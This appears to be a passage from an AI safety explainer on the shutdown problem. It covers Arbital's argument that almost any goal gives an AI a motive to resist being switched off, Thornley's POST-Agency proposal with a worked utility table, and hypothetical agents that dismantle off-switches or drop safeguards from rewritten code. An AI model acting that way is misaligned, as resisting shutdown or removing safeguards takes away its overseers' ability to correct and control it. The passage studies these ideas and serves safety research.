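| What it changes | Increases p, L or c | Reduces g to zero |
| How it protects an off-switch | Guards the switch and penalises tampering | Makes the AI content for people to use the switch |
| If the AI becomes more capable | Weakens unless the owners keep up | Still works if the motive is really absent |
| Main difficulty | Foreseeing every way round | Finding a design that works |

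Arbital calls removing the motive a major open problem. Almost any goal, even fetching coffee, gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. If its programmers make it want to have an off-switch, the AI may still not want anyone to press it. If they make it want people to act on any wish to press the switch, it may try to keep people from forming that wish.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training an agent to have preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If some other conditions also hold, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probability of each length. Suppose an agent will earn 10 units if it runs for one year and 20 if it runs for two, and there is a 50% chance that its owners shut it down after the first year. It could spend 1 unit to reduce that chance to 1%.

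| | One year | Two years | Ordinary expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the risk of shutdown | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Pay to resist shutdown | 9 | 19 | 18.9 |

An ordinary maximiser accepts a loss of 1 to avoid being shut down, but Thornley's agent doesn't, because resisting leaves it worse off by 1 however long it runs. Once the agent has nothing to gain from staying on, even a tiny friction is enough to stop it from resisting.

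But a tiny gain of some other kind can also be enough to make the agent remove the switch. If dismantling the switch saved a little electricity, the agent would be better off at both lengths and would do it. Arbital's *The AI must tolerate your safety measures* describes a similar problem with an AI that rewrites its own code. If the AI is indifferent to a safeguard in the code, it will tend to leave the safeguard out of the next version, so it needs some positive reason to keep it. Too strong a reason could also be dangerous, since an AI determined to stay inside its box might build a superintelligence outside to keep itself there.

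*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motivations that matter most are those that make an AI reject certain actions, whatever their long-term results. An honest cashier doesn't take $10 from the till even when she is sure that nobody will find out. We can still describe her as maximising expected utility if her utility function includes her dislike of stealing. Suppose it would take at least $1,000 to outweigh that dislike. Unlike the risk of getting caught, the dislike doesn't shrink as she gets better at hiding a theft, so she will keep refusing small gains however capable she becomes, though she might still steal $1 million.
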